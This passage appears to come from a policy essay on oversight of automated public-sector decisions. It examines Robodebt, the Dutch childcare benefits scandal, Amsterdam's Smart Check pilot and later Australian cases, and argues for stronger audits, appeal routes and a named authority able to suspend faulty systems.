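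There is less evidence on whether the authority to change decisions helps reviewers catch errors, though every law on the subject requires that authority. Reviewers need it to correct a decision, but the bankers and recruiters in the European study were free to reject discriminatory advice and mostly did not. What people are held accountable for also seems to matter. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that, in a flight simulation, students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than students who were accountable for other things, such as speed of response. A manager who judges reviewers only by how many files they close is therefore working against the law's purpose, whatever formal powers the reviewers have.

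The office can also reduce errors by choosing which files people review. Suppose it can pick out 2,000 doubtful recommendations, of which 20 per cent are wrong. Reviewers who catch and introduce errors at the same rates as before would correct 120 of these and make 32 new ones, reducing the city's total from 800 to 712. They would have a tenth as many files to review. If they spent the same total time, they would have ten times as long for each file and would probably catch more errors.

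The law complicates this, because the other 18,000 decisions would have no reviewer, and any that cut or refused a payment could fall under Article 22. The city could let software approve payments alone and send every refusal to a person. That would protect the people with most to lose, but the doubtful cases may not be among the refusals. In Britain, the new rules would make it easier to leave the other files to software, provided that a claimant who objects gets a real review. Her objection also helps the reviewer, because she often knows which fact in the file is wrong.

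## Whether a known fault leads to change

A reviewer who finds a factual error can restore one claimant's payment, but somebody else has to change the rule that caused the mistake. That person needs the authority to change the system or switch it off, a motive to do so, the technical means, and another way to get the work done in the meantime. If any of these is missing, an office can know about a fault for years and keep running the software. Inquiries and journalists have reconstructed several cases in enough detail to show who knew about a fault and why it lasted.

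### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services used tax records to claim back welfare payments, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office knew only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. Greggery (2023), in *Justice for Robodebt*, a lecture by the senior barrister who assisted the later public inquiry, explains the method. Software compared the employer's figure with the income the recipient had declared and asked her to explain any difference. If she did not reply, or could not explain it, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period:

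$$\text{assumed fortnightly income} = \frac{\text{income the employer reported}}{\text{fortnights in the period}}$$

Suppose a student earns $1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, stops working, and claims benefits for the other 16 fortnights of the year. Her employer reports $13,000 for the whole year, which the software averages to $500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $200, the software calculates that she was overpaid $150 in each of the 16 fortnights and owes $2,400, when she actually owes nothing.

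The department found this fault before launch, and finding it did not require seeing inside a complicated model. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an internal analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amounts. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that such debts might not be consistent with the law.

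Not all the ministers who approved the scheme knew this. In February 2015 the social services minister signed a brief stating that the law would have to change. Within six days, officials had drafted a cabinet proposal stating that it would not. Averaging was easy to understand, but officials hid it from the cabinet members voting on the proposal. The final version left it out and promised "no change to how income is assessed". The inquiry found that this wording was likely to mislead cabinet members who did not know the background.

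Warnings continued for almost five years:

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her managers and then the department's head that the method was unsound | The head did not engage with her concerns |
| January 2017 | The acting head asked for legal advice on averaging | The permanent head stopped the request |
| March 2017 | A tribunal found averaging unlawful in one person's case | The department did not appeal, but kept the scheme |
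| First half of 2017 | Consultants from PwC wrote a critical report | The permanent head decided that they should not deliver it |
| August 2018 | A law firm sent draft advice on whether averaging was lawful | Nobody had it finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that the scheme was unlawful | Eight weeks later, the government stopped raising debts on averaging alone |

The responses in the table are findings of the inquiry, not of a court. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) later found serious corrupt conduct by two officials, one of whom had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer them to prosecutors, because it had too little admissible evidence. It cleared four others, as the welfare advocacy body ACOSS (2026) notes. They included Kathryn Campbell, the department's permanent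 head until 2017, and Scott Morrison, the minister who signed the 2015 brief.

The government had a strong motive to continue because it had budgeted for savings of $4.77 billion, and officials were under pressure to deliver them. The scheme saved about $406 million and cost $971 million, a net loss of $565 million. The department also defended the scheme's accuracy with a misleading statistic. About 80 per cent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt, and critics called the other 20 per cent an error rate. But the 80 per cent included debts that the software had calculated by averaging, so the figure could not show how many debts were real.

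In 2017 the department added a manual step before it used averaging to calculate a debt. This put a person into the process but kept the faulty method. Over the next three financial years, it still used averaging for between 52 and 66 per cent of debts.

Lawsuits by two women finally forced the government to concede. After Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, then argued that the court no longer needed to rule. It could not avoid a ruling the same way when Deanna Amato sued in June, and the government conceded her case shortly before the hearing. By then, according to The New Daily (2023), the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The minister had known since July 2017 that two families each partly blamed the scheme for a relative's suicide.

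The harm did not require an inscrutable system. Taylor understood the fault but couldn't correct it, while some senior officials understood it and could have corrected it but were unwilling to. Robodebt closely fits Kroll's claim that design records usually exist but don't reach the people who need them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid parents an allowance towards childcare. If parents could not prove they had paid their own share of the cost, it often demanded the entire year's allowance back. From 2013 it also used a model trained on past cases to pick out risky applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that foreign nationality raised the risk score, and that the staff who reviewed high-scoring applications did not know why the scores were high.

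The tax office's own legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote in March 2017 that the office had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. That August the National Ombudsman published a critical report on the same group, which included more than 200 families. Yet the country's highest administrative court kept accepting the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020 and blamed the government, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned a month later. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

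The reviewers could not understand the model, which made discrimination harder to notice. But the model only helped decide whom the office investigated. The debts were ruinously large because of a rule that any lawyer could read, and removing nationality from the model would not have reduced any of them. Parents were powerless because even the courts upheld the rule, and officials who had read Palmen's advice were unwilling to act on it.

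### A system that a city tested and dropped

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, which followed the project with two other newsrooms, describes a readable model with 15 inputs. Tests before launch showed that it wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data. In 2023, the city piloted the model on real applications for three months. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November, after spending about €500,000.

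Amsterdam was in a good position to end its pilot. It had measured the fault, the responsible alderman had the authority to end it, caseworkers were still choosing cases without the model, and nobody had built the expected savings into a national budget. A pilot is much easier to stop than a system that thousands of decisions depend on, which is a good reason to test before that dependence develops. After the pilot ended, the city still relied on its caseworkers' judgement, which may also be biased.

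### Newer faults in Australia

A later Australian case began with a genuine lack of understanding. Parliament changed the law in 2022 so that officials had to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling payments, but nobody updated the software, which kept cancelling them automatically. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that people wrongly assumed the team drafting the law knew how the software worked. Outside lawyers noticed the fault in September 2023 while advising on something else. The employment department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations.

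IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that 9,642 people were affected and that quality checks missed the fault for over two years. The department did not know about the fault for the first 17 months, but the cancellations continued for another ten months after it heard of the problem. If the cancellations came at an even rate, about 3,500 of them happened in those ten months.

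In another Australian system, staff are not allowed to correct the algorithm's mistakes. Since November 2025, the algorithm has set the level of home care that older people receive. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* reports that the government removed assessors' power to override it, against expert advice, to get consistent results. About 800 people had asked for a review by April 2026. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in October that many results were inappropriate and, according to Dubbo Photo News' *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, recommended letting assessors override them. Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) notes that the Ombudsman did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy, so nobody yet knows how often it is wrong. The government has promised an independent review in the first half of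 2027.

The same four questions produce different answers in each case:

| System | Fault first visible | Who knew | Change or stop | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2014 | Officials and government lawyers | November 2019 | Will |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2017 at the latest | Tax officials, the Ombudsman | Repayment rule: October 2019 | Will; parents lacked power |
| Smart Check | Before launch and in the 2023 pilot | The city | November 2023 | No long delay |
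| Job seekers' payments | September 2023 | The employment department | July 2024 | Understanding, then slow action |
| Aged care | By April 2026 | Assessors, applicants | Assessors still had no override in October 2026 | Power |

### The dispute over nH Predict

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, the company that sold the health score Obermeyer and colleagues examined, used it for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public insurance for older people. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the company in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that it let the software override doctors and cut off care that patients were entitled to. UnitedHealth denies this and maintains that the tool is only a guide, and that it bases coverage decisions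 on Medicare's criteria.

The lawsuit alleges an error rate of 90 per cent, because patients who appeal win about nine times in ten. It also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, which would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals for every 10,000 refusals. That reversal rate is alarming, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so it does not show that 90 per cent of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong.

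In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. The news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers had pressed staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. If so, staff lacked the power to correct errors, and the company was unwilling to correct them. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true or established either of these points, so it is too early to draw a conclusion.

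### Green's proposal for approval in advance

Green wants to replace reliance on human reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why the decision should involve one at all. It could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. The agency would also have to provide evidence that any human check works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then have to publish the justification and win approval through a democratic public review.

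A city could not cite its reviewers as a safeguard if they added more errors than they removed. The department that ran Robodebt would have had to publish a test in which 95 per cent of debts calculated by income averaging differed from the manually calculated amount.

But elected ministers approved Robodebt on the basis of a misleading document, so Green's proposal works only if outsiders can check the agency's evidence. Democratic approval also does not guarantee a fair rule, since the Dutch parliament had passed the law that the tax office applied harshly.

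The required evidence may also be expensive. Suppose officials decide 90 per cent of claims correctly, and a city wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement to 92 per cent. It would need about 3,200 decisions made with the algorithm and 3,200 made without it, and it would have to establish the right answer for each one. Few small towns could afford that, although several could share a trial.

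Approval also takes time, and the delay harms people if the existing process is worse than the new one. Robodebt's rushed introduction shows the danger of moving too quickly. A sensible version of the rule would require approval to start using a system but never to suspend it.

Capture is harder to fix because the agency writes its own justification, often with figures from the company selling the software, and the people most affected may have no time to attend a hearing. An independent body with its own experts would help. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the Australian government consider creating one with the power to audit automated decisions. The government accepted nearly all of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. But Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) reported in November that officials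 were still working on a legal framework for automated decisions and had given no date for a draft.

### Audit-washing

A weak audit can make a faulty system harder to stop. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* defines "audit-washing" as the use of inadequate audits that give false assurance about problematic or illegal practices. In one example, Google submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company during the same period. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals rather than an outside standard.

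Robodebt is a more damaging example. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, the Department of Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then provided the advice but falsely claimed that the human services department had changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman relied heavily on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then cited the Ombudsman's report as a defence. In 2019 the Ombudsman removed a section on legality from a follow-up report after the new head of the human services department objected to it.

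Even a good audit can fail to bring about change if nobody has to act on it. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and two years later the auditors published 89 pages of often severe criticism. The audit was independent and informative, but the auditors could not make Facebook change anything. The company promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all of them.

The risk of false assurance justifies strengthening auditors' powers rather than abandoning audits. An auditor should be able to demand documents, publish without the organisation's consent and require a written answer to each finding by a fixed date. The inquiry proposed a legal duty on departments to assist the Ombudsman, which addresses the power to demand documents.

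### Keeping the power to stop

The evidence in these cases is strongest for routes of appeal, because lawsuits ended Robodebt when internal warnings had not. Appeals are slow, though, and an agency can settle individual complaints without changing the system. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended tracking important tribunal rulings, bringing them to senior officials' attention and publishing them. Courts could also be allowed to finish a case after an agency has cancelled the debt in dispute. Appeals still miss people who never respond. In Robodebt's 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of recipients did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them.

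A named person should have the authority to suspend the system. The head of the employment department used such authority in July 2024, which shows it can work, but the ten-month wait shows it needs a deadline. A city could require this person to suspend the system, or publish reasons for keeping it, within 14 days of a serious legal doubt. No study has tested a deadline like this.

Trained staff and a manual fallback made it easier for Amsterdam to stop. They are not enough by themselves, since Australia had a manual method before Robodebt. Staff also need someone who will listen to them. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people it affects. This is a theory rather than an experimental result, but Taylor's unanswered warnings fit it well.

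Contract rights to records, old versions and notice of changes matter most when an office rents its software. None of the cases here tests these rights, because the main faults lay in the organisations' own rules and conduct. The argument for these rights rests on rented models like those Facchini audited, which changed or disappeared within a year.

These cases provide no direct evidence for rehearsed shutdowns either, but a rehearsal would quickly show whether a fallback works. A city with 20,000 claims a year receives about 91 each working day. If a manual decision takes 40 minutes, the city needs about 61 hours of staff time a day. Five people who each spend six hours a day on claims can decide only 45, so the backlog would grow by 46 a day and pass 900 within four weeks. A rehearsal would let the city discover this shortage and train five more people before any court order to turn the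 software off.
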